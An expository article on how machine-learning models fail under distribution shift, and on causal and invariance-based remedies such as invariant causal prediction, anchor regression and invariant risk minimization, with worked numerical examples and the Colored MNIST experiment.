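# Causal and invariance-based learning as a remedy for failures under distribution shift

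## Distribution shift, spurious correlation and causal models

A machine-learning model predicts a target from a set of features. Its designers fit it to training examples with known targets, then use it on new cases where the target is unknown. The standard theory of why this should work assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the training examples and occur with the same frequencies, which is often false. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on, and it can make a model perform badly even if the model did very well on test data from the original source. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Translating more UN documents is an ordinary statistical problem, but translating requests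 from the public, which have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies, is a different and harder one.

One proposed remedy, drawn from the study of causation, is for a model to rely on the mechanism that produces the target. The argument is that this mechanism tends to stay the same even when correlations appear or disappear with circumstances.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with labelled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network trained on these pictures reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The association between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but need not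 hold elsewhere.

The network made no statistical mistake. Bottou makes the same point in his slides *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, using a system meant to recognise the action of making a phone call in still images. The system may answer yes for a person who is merely near a telephone. This answer is usually correct in a typical collection of photographs, where most people near a telephone are making a call, but it is useless for recognising the action itself.

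### Average risk and worst-case risk

An environment is one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution: a country, a hospital, a year, a camera. Write X for the features, Y for the target, f for the prediction rule and ℓ for a loss function, which puts a number on how bad a prediction is. The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

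Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss. It is "empirical" because it uses the average over a finite sample in place of the expected loss.

In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two training environments, with 80% of the cows in pasture in one and 90% in the other. Suppose that the camels mirror the cows, with 80% and 90% of them in desert and the rest on grass, and that the two data sets are equally large. The landscape rule "green means cow" then errs on 20% of the pictures in the first environment and 10% in the second, or 15% on average. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's shape errs on 18% of pictures in every environment because some are blurred. Given only these two rules, ordinary training picks the landscape rule. In a third environment where every cow stands on sand and every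 camel on grass, the landscape rule errs on every picture, while the shape rule still errs on 18%.

A different yardstick captures what went wrong. The worst-case risk, or out-of-distribution risk, is the risk in whichever environment is least favourable to the rule:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The maximum is over all environments that might arise, including the few used for training. By this measure, the shape rule scores 18% and the landscape rule scores 100%.

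Whether the problem can be solved depends on which environments belong to that set. If any environment is allowed, there is no solution. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. The pictures alone could not reveal the change. Any method for coping with shift therefore rests on an assumption about what can change and what cannot. Arjovsky describes the field as a search for such assumptions, which must be weak enough to be roughly true of real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from them.

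Training data already contain some evidence about what changes, unless pooling has removed it. The background correlation was 80% in one country and 90% in the other, which suggests that it is spurious. Pooling the data removes this variation, yet pooling and shuffling are standard practice. MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits, combines digits from different writers and conditions, shuffled so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. As Bottou puts it, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" His phone-call detector would benefit from film frames as a second environment, because films also show people just before they pick up the phone and just after they hang up. Domain generalization is the task of training on several environments to predict well in an unseen one.

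### Kinds of shift

The usual classification of shifts starts from the fact that one can split the joint distribution of features and target in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)\,P(X) = P(X|Y)\,P(Y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives a short version of the resulting scheme, and most of the examples come from the textbook chapter.

| Kind | What changes | What stays | Example |
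|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | A model learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X), in the strict definition | The same soft drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States |

The terms vary from paper to paper (concept shift is also called concept drift, and label shift is also called prior probability shift), and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to bring them under one scheme in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. The categories also overlap more than the table suggests. Suppose 90% of people with a disease cough, and 10% of people without it do. If half of the people tested are sick, someone who coughs has a 90% chance of having the disease. If only 5% are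 sick, that chance falls to about 32%, by Bayes' rule. This is a pure label shift, since the sick and the healthy cough as often as before, but P(Y|X) has changed a lot. So if concept shift is defined loosely as any change in P(Y|X), a label shift is usually also a concept shift.

The shift in the cow example is also hard to classify. A person who sees the whole picture can tell that a cow on a beach is a cow, so P(Y|X) is unchanged for the full image and this is covariate shift. For the background alone it is concept shift, because sand indicated a camel in the training data and no longer does. Covariate shift can still harm a model that looks at the full image. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) warns that a learner with finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where training examples are plentiful and badly where the new ones lie.

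Standard corrections exist for the first two kinds. Under covariate shift, one can weight each training example by how much more probable its features are in the new environment than in the old. Under label shift, one can estimate the new class frequencies from a classifier's outputs and its confusion matrix, then reweight the examples in the same way. Both corrections need at least unlabelled data from the new environment, which is unavailable in domain generalization. The first also fails if the new environment contains cases that had no chance of appearing in the old one, because their weight would be infinite. For an abrupt concept shift, there are few standard remedies besides collecting new labels and retraining.

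Real failures rarely fit one row of the table. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so the company used blood from university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using age, hormones, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The chapter classifies this as extreme covariate shift, but P(Y|X) seems to have changed as well, unless the blood carried some unmistakable mark of the illness. In the company's data an older man's hormone profile indicated disease, and among real patients it would not. The classification records which distributions changed, but not why they changed or which will change next time. Causal models are an attempt to supply that information.

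### A causal model of a disease

A structural causal model is a set of equations, each giving one variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise. For example, the variables could be smoking as a risk factor (R), a lung disease (D) and a cough as a symptom (S).

$$R \leftarrow N_R \qquad D \leftarrow f_D(R, N_D) \qquad S \leftarrow f_S(D, N_S)$$

The arrows matter because each equation describes how a variable is produced and cannot be read in reverse. Factors outside the model determine who smokes, smoking and chance determine who falls ill, and illness and chance determine who coughs. The noise terms N are independent of one another and stand for everything the model leaves out. The variables inside a function are the parents of the variable it produces, so if the target is the disease, smoking is its only causal parent. The cough is an anticausal feature, meaning an effect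 of the target. Both features help predict the disease, and in a stable population the cough may well be the better predictor.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues treat each intervention as generating a new environment, which makes the vague idea of "changed circumstances" precise. A tax on cigarettes changes the first equation. Fewer people smoke and fewer fall ill, but a smoker's chance of illness stays the same, so a predictor based on smoking is still correct. A new cough syrup changes the third equation. Suppose it suppresses half of all coughs, among both the sick and the healthy, in the population where half the people have the disease. Before the syrup, a patient without a cough had a 10% chance of being ill. Afterwards the chance is about 37%, and a doctor or computer that still treats the absence of a cough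 as a sign of health will miss many cases. The syrup does not affect the predictor based on smoking.

This result can fail in two ways. The first is an intervention on the disease's own equation. If a vaccine is introduced, smoking no longer predicts the illness as it did, and no choice of features made in advance would have helped. Causal methods therefore offer no guarantees for environments with such changes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow slightly more variation than earlier work did. They let the amount of noise in the target vary within limits, as long as the target's average value, given its parents, stays fixed.

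The second is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both the features and the target. Suppose many people in a town work in a mine, where dust damages their lungs, and miners smoke more than others. If the data don't record who is a miner, smoking will look more dangerous than it is, partly because smokers are more likely to have breathed the dust. A model trained on these data will overestimate the risk to smokers in a town without a mine. P(D|R) differs between the two towns even though the biology is the same and smoking is a genuine cause in both. Relying on true causes therefore protects a predictor only if the data include the causes that matter.

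### From economics to machine learning

These ideas are older than machine learning. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed them under the name of autonomy, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. For Haavelmo, a relation had more autonomy the wider the range of structural changes under which it would still hold. His example was a car. By testing it on a flat, dry road, one can work out the precise top speed for each position of the gas pedal. This rule is good enough to drive by, but a fault in any working part can make it wrong. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, which describe how the parts work, hold whether or not some other part is broken. Haavelmo added that autonomy is relative to a class of possible changes, and that judging which relations have it takes knowledge of the subject, not logic alone.

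*Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the modern treatment of interventions to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo. Haavelmo asked what would happen if a government adjusted its spending to hold national income at a chosen level. He answered by altering the equation for income and keeping those for consumption and investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this by "wiping out" the equation of the manipulated variable, and Pearl and others carried the operation over to causal graphs, where it became the do-operator. The notation distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(D | S = no cough) is the share of ill people among those who don't cough, whereas P(D | do(S = no cough)) is the share after everyone's cough has been stopped with syrup. The latter equals the share in the whole population, because the syrup doesn't cure the illness.

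Schölkopf and colleagues brought this line of thought into machine learning. They assumed that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of the distribution of the cause, so knowing one gives no information about the other, and a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example of genetic splicing, the sequences differ statistically between species, but the basic splicing machinery may be stable across evolution, so a model of the machinery might transfer. Under this assumption, a model that predicts an effect from its cause has to learn only the mechanism, while the relation used to predict a cause from its effect also depends on how common the cause is, as with the cough whose meaning depended on how common the disease was. Much of machine learning predicts causes from effects. In handwriting recognition, for example, a person's intention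 to write a 7 causes the image, and the program has to infer the intention from the image.

One consequence of the assumption can be tested without any distribution shift. Unlabelled inputs give more information about P(X), which should not help in learning P(Y|X) if X is the cause, but may help if X is an effect. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results, after sorting the data sets by their own judgement of the causal direction. In the regression problems, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156) and made no significant difference on the nine they judged causal (p = 0.6523). The pattern fits the hypothesis, but the samples are small, the sorting was subjective, and failure to find an effect in nine data sets is weak evidence that none exists. The test also does not show whether causal knowledge helps when the distribution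 shifts.

Later methods rest on a stronger claim, that a learner that captures the mechanism producing the target should keep working when everything else changes. Arjovsky and colleagues state this precisely: a predictor attains the lowest possible worst-case risk if and only if it uses only the causal parents of the target. In the medical example, the parents can at least be named. In a photograph, the features are hundreds of thousands of correlated pixels, and it is hard to believe that one pixel causes another, let alone that a pixel causes the cow in the picture. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this and place the causal relations among the objects in front of the camera, so a learner must recover something like those objects from the pixels before it can identify which of them are causes.

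## Why a predictor built on causes should survive a shift

When the features are named quantities, such as smoking or a cough, it takes only a few lines to prove that causal parents give the lowest worst-case risk. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves this for linear prediction with squared error and then for nonlinear rules.

### The worst-case theorem

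Their starting point is a set S of features such that the target, given those features, has the same distribution in every environment:

$$P^e(Y \mid X_S) = P^{e'}(Y \mid X_S) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

A set of features S is called invariant if P(Y|X_S) is the same in every environment. Covariate shift is the special case in which the set of all features is invariant. Let f_S be the rule that predicts the mean of Y given the features in S. The theorem is that no rule, even one that uses every feature, has a lower worst-case risk than f_S across all environments that leave P(Y|X_S) unchanged.

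*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) shows why with a proof that compares f_S with any other rule f. For any permitted environment, we can construct a second one that keeps the target and the features in S as they were but draws the remaining features at random, independently of everything else. The second environment is also permitted, because Y still depends on X_S as before. The remaining features are pure noise there, so f cannot do better than f_S. Because f_S ignores those features, its risk is the same in both environments. The risk of f in the second environment is therefore at least as high as the risk of f_S in the first.

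Causes help identify which features form an invariant set, though the proof itself does not mention them. If the environments arise from interventions in a structural causal model, the causal parents of Y form such a set, provided that the data include all of them and no intervention changes the equation for Y. The argument also assumes that interventions on the other variables may be of any kind and size, which allows the scrambled environment in the proof. Without this assumption, a predictor that uses only the causal parents may be needlessly conservative. For example, if the way a disease produces a cough never changes, smoking and coughing together also form an invariant set, and a predictor that ignores the cough loses accuracy without gaining robustness.

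The third premise matters even more when there is a hidden confounder. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) examines when the causal function, meaning the true effect of the features on the target, still minimizes the worst-case risk. It does so if the interventions break the dependence between the features and the confounder or, in linear models, if they make the features vary without limit in every direction. Under milder interventions, another rule may do better, but the strength of the confounding limits how far that rule can differ from the causal function.

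Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that training data can show that P(Y|X_S) has stayed the same so far, but not that it will stay the same in a future environment. The assumption that it will is more plausible in some fields than in others. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) refers to the Lucas critique in economics, which concerns people who change their behaviour in response to a new policy. When they do, an intervention on a feature may also alter the mechanism of the target, in which case the second premise fails.

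Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, also reverses the link, formulating causality itself as the solution to a worst-case risk problem. This suggests that we could find causes by looking for stable predictions, but it also makes the value of causal prediction depend on how bad the worst case is.

### What the protection costs

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example simple enough to work out by hand. N(0, s) denotes Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance s.

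$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, s) \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, s) \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1)$$

X₁ is the cause of the target and X₂ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. (The paper's formulas for the regression weights contain σ where they need this variance.)

Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. This is the causal rule, Ŷ = X₁. Regressing Y on both features gives

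$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{s+1}\,X_1 + \frac{s}{s+1}\,X_2$$

The effect X₂ differs from Y by noise of variance 1, and the cause X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance s, so least squares puts s times as much weight on X₂ as on X₁. The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the same weights as training at s = 15, which are 1/16 and 15/16.

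In a new environment with s = 15 and no other change, the pooled rule has a mean squared error of 15/16, or about 0.94, while the causal rule has an error of 15. Y has a variance of 30, so the causal rule explains half of the variation and the pooled rule explains 97% of it.

Now suppose the mechanism of the effect changes, so that X₂ = kY + N(0, 1). Training took place at k = 1. Write N_Y and N₂ for the noise in Y and X₂. The pooled rule now misses the target by

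$$Y - \tfrac{1}{16}X_1 - \tfrac{15}{16}X_2 = \tfrac{15}{16}(1-k)\,X_1 + \left(1 - \tfrac{15}{16}k\right)N_Y - \tfrac{15}{16}\,N_2$$

Squaring this and averaging at s = 15 gives the errors below.

| Slope k of the effect | Error of the pooled rule | Error of the causal rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 109.9 | 15 |
| 0 | 29.1 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 15 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.94 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 15 |
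| 2 | 25.5 | 15 |

The two errors are equal when 15k² − 31k + 8 = 0, which gives k ≈ 0.30 and k ≈ 1.76. The pooled rule is better between those values, so the slope can fall by more than two thirds, or rise by three quarters, before the causal rule does better. The pooled rule's error grows without limit as k moves further outside this range. Arjovsky and colleagues mention an intervention that sets X₂ to a million, which would make the pooled rule predict about 937,500. The causal rule is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk, provided the noise in Y itself stays within limits.

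In this example, the causal rule's squared error is about 14 higher than the pooled rule's in every environment that resembles the training data, and it is lower only under strong shifts. Which rule does better on average depends on how much k varies. If k varies around 1 across future environments with a standard deviation of τ, the pooled rule's average error is about 0.94 + 26.4τ², which passes the causal rule's error of 15 at τ ≈ 0.73. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for a Gaussian model with the same structure. They showed that the invariant rule is never worse on average than pooling if the slope of the effect averages zero across environments, and that for any other average slope it is better once the variance of the slope is large enough.

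Minimizing the largest error among the training environments would not give the same protection, because the size of the training errors does not show that the effect, X₂, is unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, this approach amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors. In this example, minimizing any such average puts a weight between 10/11 and 20/21 on X₂, because the slope is unchanged in both training environments.

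### Finding the causes: invariant causal prediction

The example assumes that someone already knows which variable is the cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find out from data. If the causal parents form an invariant set, one can search for invariant sets and see what they have in common. Invariant causal prediction, in its faster version, works as follows:

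1. Choose a subset of the features and regress Y on it, using the pooled data from all environments.
2. Compute the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y. Test whether their mean and variance are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they differ significantly.
3. Do this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Report the features that belong to every accepted subset.

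In a variant of the example, the noise in Y always has variance 10 and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 10 to 20. With enough data, the method rejects the empty subset because Y varies more in the second environment. It also rejects X₂ alone, because the relation between X₂ and Y depends on how much Y varies. It accepts X₁ alone, because the residuals from predicting Y with X₁ have variance 10 in both environments. It also accepts X₁ and X₂ together, because the equation for X₂ doesn't change. The only feature in both accepted subsets is X₁, the true cause.

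The last step limits how often the method names a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes its own test with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the output contains only true causes. So the chance of naming even one false cause is at most 5%, however many subsets the method tests. This guarantee doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions affected, as long as they did not change the target's own equation.

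The guarantee fails if the invariance assumption does. In the original example, the noise in Y doubles between the environments, so the residuals of the true causal rule have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a test for equal residuals is unsuited to this case. Peters and colleagues argue that when their assumptions are violated, the method tends to reject every subset and so identifies no causes. That would happen here with unlimited data. With a thousand examples per environment, however, the method would usually report the effect, X₂, as the cause. The test would reject X₁ but accept both X₂ alone and the two features together, because their residual variances differ between environments by only about 2% and 4%, too little for the test to detect.

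Searching every subset of features also quickly becomes slow as the number of features grows. With p features there are 2ᵖ subsets, which is 64 for 6 features, 1,024 for 10 and about a billion for 30. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues timed a similar search at 0.067 seconds for 6 features and 1.57 seconds for 10. At the latter speed per subset, 30 features would take about 19 days. Researchers can first narrow the features down with a standard selection method, or limit the size of the subsets, but they then have to assume that they haven't excluded a cause. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) applies recent advances in combinatorial optimization to the search. Even with these methods, subset search is impractical for the pixels of a photograph.

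The method is also conservative. Given a single environment, or several identical ones, it identifies no causes, because the empty subset passes the test. More varied environments can only add to the causes it can identify. In linear Gaussian models, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all the causes. Peters and colleagues tried the method on records of 4,739 American school pupils with 13 attributes, grouped into environments by distance to the nearest four-year college. It accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of attributes. Only test scores and having a father without a college degree had a clear effect on whether a pupil later earned a degree.

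A stricter test used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The ordinary samples served as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To check a claim that gene A influences gene B, the researchers looked at the strain without A, which they had left out of the analysis that produced the claim. They counted the claim as correct if the activity of B in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this criterion, so that is how often a random guess would be correct.

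The method produced eight claims that the researchers could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand attempts. Each of four rival methods got at most two of its eight highest-ranked pairs right. The success rate depended on the settings. When the researchers loosened the requirement on how well the model must fit, the method made 21 claims and 9 were correct, which is still far above chance. But the 9.2% of pairs that meet the criterion amount to roughly 800,000, many of them presumably indirect effects, so the method found very few of the influences that exist. The experiment tested whether the method identifies causes correctly and did not measure prediction error under a shift.

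This caution is a handicap for prediction. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that if all environments are alike, invariant causal prediction uses no features and so predicts the same average for everyone. Their method changes the last step by picking the accepted subset with the lowest error on held-out data. That subset may include effects of the target. In simulations with six features, three of them causal, the method beat pooling and did as well as a regression on the true causes once there were more than five training environments.

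This gain in accuracy weakens the protection. The method can exclude a feature only if the feature's relation to the target changed noticeably during training. In the variant of the example above, it would choose both X₁ and X₂, and a later change in the slope k would hurt it as much as it would hurt any pooled rule that relies on X₂.

### Choosing how much protection to buy: anchor regression

Both methods either keep a feature or drop it. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) instead adjust the weights according to the size of the expected shift. They argue that a rule that guards against arbitrarily large shifts is too conservative, because real shifts are seldom that large.

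Their method needs an anchor A, a variable that comes from outside the system and makes the data vary, such as the laboratory or period a sample came from. Let r = Y − Xᵀb be the residual of a linear rule with weights b, and let P_A r be the part of the residual that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is an environment label, P_A r is simply the average residual in each environment. Anchor regression chooses the weights that minimize

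$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - P_A r)^2\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[(P_A r)^2\right]$$

The first term measures the errors within environments, and the second measures how much the average error differs between them. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between environments. As γ grows, the method pushes the average residual in every environment towards zero, and in the limit it becomes instrumental variables regression, an old method from economics. This recovers the causal effect if the anchor is a valid instrument, meaning that it moves the features, is unrelated to the hidden confounders and influences the target only through the features.

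The main theorem covers linear models in which interventions add a shift to some of the variables. In these models, the expression above equals the worst-case risk over all shifts that point in the same directions as those the anchor produced in training and are at most √γ times as large. Someone who expects future shifts up to three times as large as past ones would therefore set γ to 9.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a feature X, a target Y and a hidden confounder H:

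$$X \leftarrow A + H + N_X \qquad Y \leftarrow X + 2H + N_Y$$

The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. Least squares gives X a weight of 5/3, because a high X also suggests a high H. In general the weight is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), so γ = 5 gives 9/7, and the weight approaches 1 as γ grows. Now replace the anchor by a constant shift of size t. The mean squared errors follow from the equations:

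| Shift t in X | Least squares (γ = 1) | Anchor regression (γ = 5) | Causal effect (γ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Least squares is best for shifts up to about 1.5, and the causal effect predicts better than γ = 5 only for shifts beyond about 3.5. γ = 5 has the lowest possible worst-case error for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. Least squares also protects against shifts up to size 1, because the training data already contained shifts of that size.

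The causal rule loses its advantage if the shift occurs in the hidden confounder. In the same equations, a shift of size t in H adds 4t² to the error of the causal rule but only about 1.8t² to that of least squares, whose larger weight on X picks up part of the change in H. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report a similar case in which the causal rule did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength. The worst-case theorem does not apply here because the data do not include all the parents of Y.

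Anchor regression can handle some of these cases because its anchor may influence the target or the hidden confounder directly. According to *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), the method gives up the ability to infer causes but keeps the robustness. The paper also extends the method from linear models to boosted decision trees, for use on hospital data.

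Choosing γ requires judgement, because past data do not show how large future shifts will be. The guarantee also covers only directions in which the training data varied. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) notes that the method also requires a recorded anchor, a linear model and additive shifts. A successor called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients) also allows interventions that add random noise.

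These limits matter for the example of Arjovsky and colleagues. Its two training environments differ in the variance of the variables, but every variable averages zero in both. With the environment label as anchor, the average residual is therefore zero whatever the weights, so the second term vanishes and anchor regression gives the pooled rule for every positive γ. The cause can still be distinguished from the effect because the best weight on X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, while the best weight on X₂ alone changes. The penalty in invariant risk minimization is meant to detect this kind of difference.

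## How invariant risk minimization works

Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression both start from a list of named variables, which a photograph doesn't have. A given pixel may show a cow's flank in one picture and grass in the next. An animal's shape is a pattern across thousands of pixels, so no subset of pixels captures the shape and leaves out the background. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed that the learner construct its own features from the pixels, and that the invariance requirement apply to those features.

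### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the prediction rule into two parts. A representation Φ, usually a neural network, turns the raw input into features. A classifier w, usually the network's last layer, turns those features into a prediction. The paper calls w a classifier even when the target is a number. IRM looks for a representation for which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

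In the cow example, suppose that Φ reports only the landscape. The best classifier would then be 80% sure of a cow on seeing green in the first country and 90% sure in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ reports the animal's shape, the best classifier is the same in both countries. IRM looks for the most accurate rule that has this property:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

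The constraint turns ordinary training into a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment.

For the usual loss functions, the best classifier predicts the average of Y given the features, so the constraint requires this average to be the same in every environment where the same feature values occur. Invariant causal prediction has a stricter requirement, that the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. IRM can therefore accept the true cause even if the noise in the target changes between environments.

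It also differs from a common approach in domain adaptation, which is to find features whose own distribution is the same everywhere. That approach fails when the classes change in frequency. Suppose half of the cases are positive in the old environment and 90% in the new one. A classifier that is accurate in the old environment calls half of the cases positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, it will also call half of the new cases positive, and at most 60% of its answers there can be correct. (The paper puts the limit at 20%, but such a classifier could still be right about 50% of the cases as positives and 10% as negatives.)

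### From the constraint to a penalty

Solving the two-level problem directly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derived a simpler version called IRMv1. They first replaced the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment.

For squared error, Arjovsky and colleagues used a smooth penalty that measures how far w is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier in that environment. They did not use the distance between w and the best classifier because that distance can jump suddenly. Suppose the representation contains an effect of the target multiplied by a small number c. The best classifier can undo the scaling by giving that feature a huge weight, so the distance grows without limit as c approaches zero, then drops to zero when c equals zero. An optimizer that takes small steps cannot find such a minimum.

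Dividing all the features by a thousand and multiplying the classifier's weights w by a thousand makes the penalty a million times smaller without changing any prediction. To prevent this, "Invariant Risk Minimization" fixes the classifier and lets only the representation change. The paper also proves that in the linear case a single fixed number, w = 1.0, is enough. The representation then produces the prediction itself, and the classifier is a dummy that multiplies it by one.

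Finally, they wrote the penalty as the squared gradient of the risk with respect to this dummy, which works for other loss functions too:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The gradient is zero in an environment if multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below one would not reduce the error there. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, put the condition for squared error in terms of the prediction o:

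$$\mathbb{E}[oY] = \mathbb{E}[o^2] \quad \text{in every environment}$$

Neither side of this equation has to be the same across environments. IRMv1 therefore imposes a much weaker condition than the original constraint, and this weakness is one source of the counterexamples later researchers found.

### The penalty in the two-feature example

The example with one cause X₁ and one effect X₂ shows how the penalty works. Its two training environments have noise variance s = 10 and s = 20. For a rule Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂, the gradient with respect to the dummy classifier is

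$$g = 2\left[s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2\right]$$

The pooled rule has a = 1/16 and b = 15/16, which gives g ≈ +0.59 in the first environment and g ≈ −0.59 in the second. Its predictions are about 1.5% too large in the first and 0.8% too small in the second. These scale errors cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not correct them. The causal rule, a = 1 and b = 0, has a gradient of zero in both environments.

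Only one other linear rule has zero penalty in both environments. The gradient can be zero at two different values of s only if the expression in round brackets and b² are both zero, which means b = 0 and a is either 1 or 0. Setting a = 0 gives the null rule, which always predicts zero. Its squared errors add up to 60 over the two environments, compared with 30 for the causal rule, so the error term excludes it.

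The pooled rule has a total error of 1.875 and a total squared gradient of about 0.687, so the causal rule scores better once λ exceeds 28.125/0.687, or about 41. But training can choose any weights, and at λ = 41 a blend with weights of about 0.6 on each feature scores 10.7, far better than either rule. Minimizing the IRMv1 objective for larger values of λ gives the following rules. The last two columns show their errors at s = 15, first with the effect's slope k at its training value of 1 and then with the slope reversed.

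| λ | Weight on the cause | Weight on the effect | Error at k = 1 | Error at k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pooled rule) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 109.9 |
| 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 3.6 | 51.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.9 | 19.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| ∞ (causal rule) | 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The weight on the effect shrinks slowly as λ increases. Near the causal rule, the penalty grows only with the fourth power of that weight, so multiplying λ by ten roughly halves the weight. Arjovsky and colleagues' demonstration code multiplies the error term by 0.00001, equivalent to setting λ to 100,000. Huh and Baidya warn that such large penalties make training slow and unstable.

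The starting point of training can also matter, because the rules with zero penalty may be several separate points. For a linear rule with two features, the weights that give zero penalty in one environment form an ellipse, and the solutions lie where the ellipses for all environments meet. In the example above, the ellipses meet only at the causal rule and the null rule. In a similar problem that Huh and Baidya constructed, they meet at four points, and most training runs did not end at the causal one.

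### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causes and ten effects. In some versions, they added hidden confounders or mixed the features so that no single input was a cause. IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training and invariant causal prediction did in all eight versions. In most versions, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training.

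Their best-known experiment uses images. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, with two complications:

1. A quarter of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A model that recognises every digit perfectly therefore scores 75%.
2. Each digit is red or green, and the colour depends on the label after the errors have gone in. It disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

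The structure matches the two-feature example, with the digit's shape as a cause of the label and its colour as an effect. A model that uses only colour is right in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but in only 10% of test cases. Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, so a model that minimizes training error will rely more on colour.

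| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

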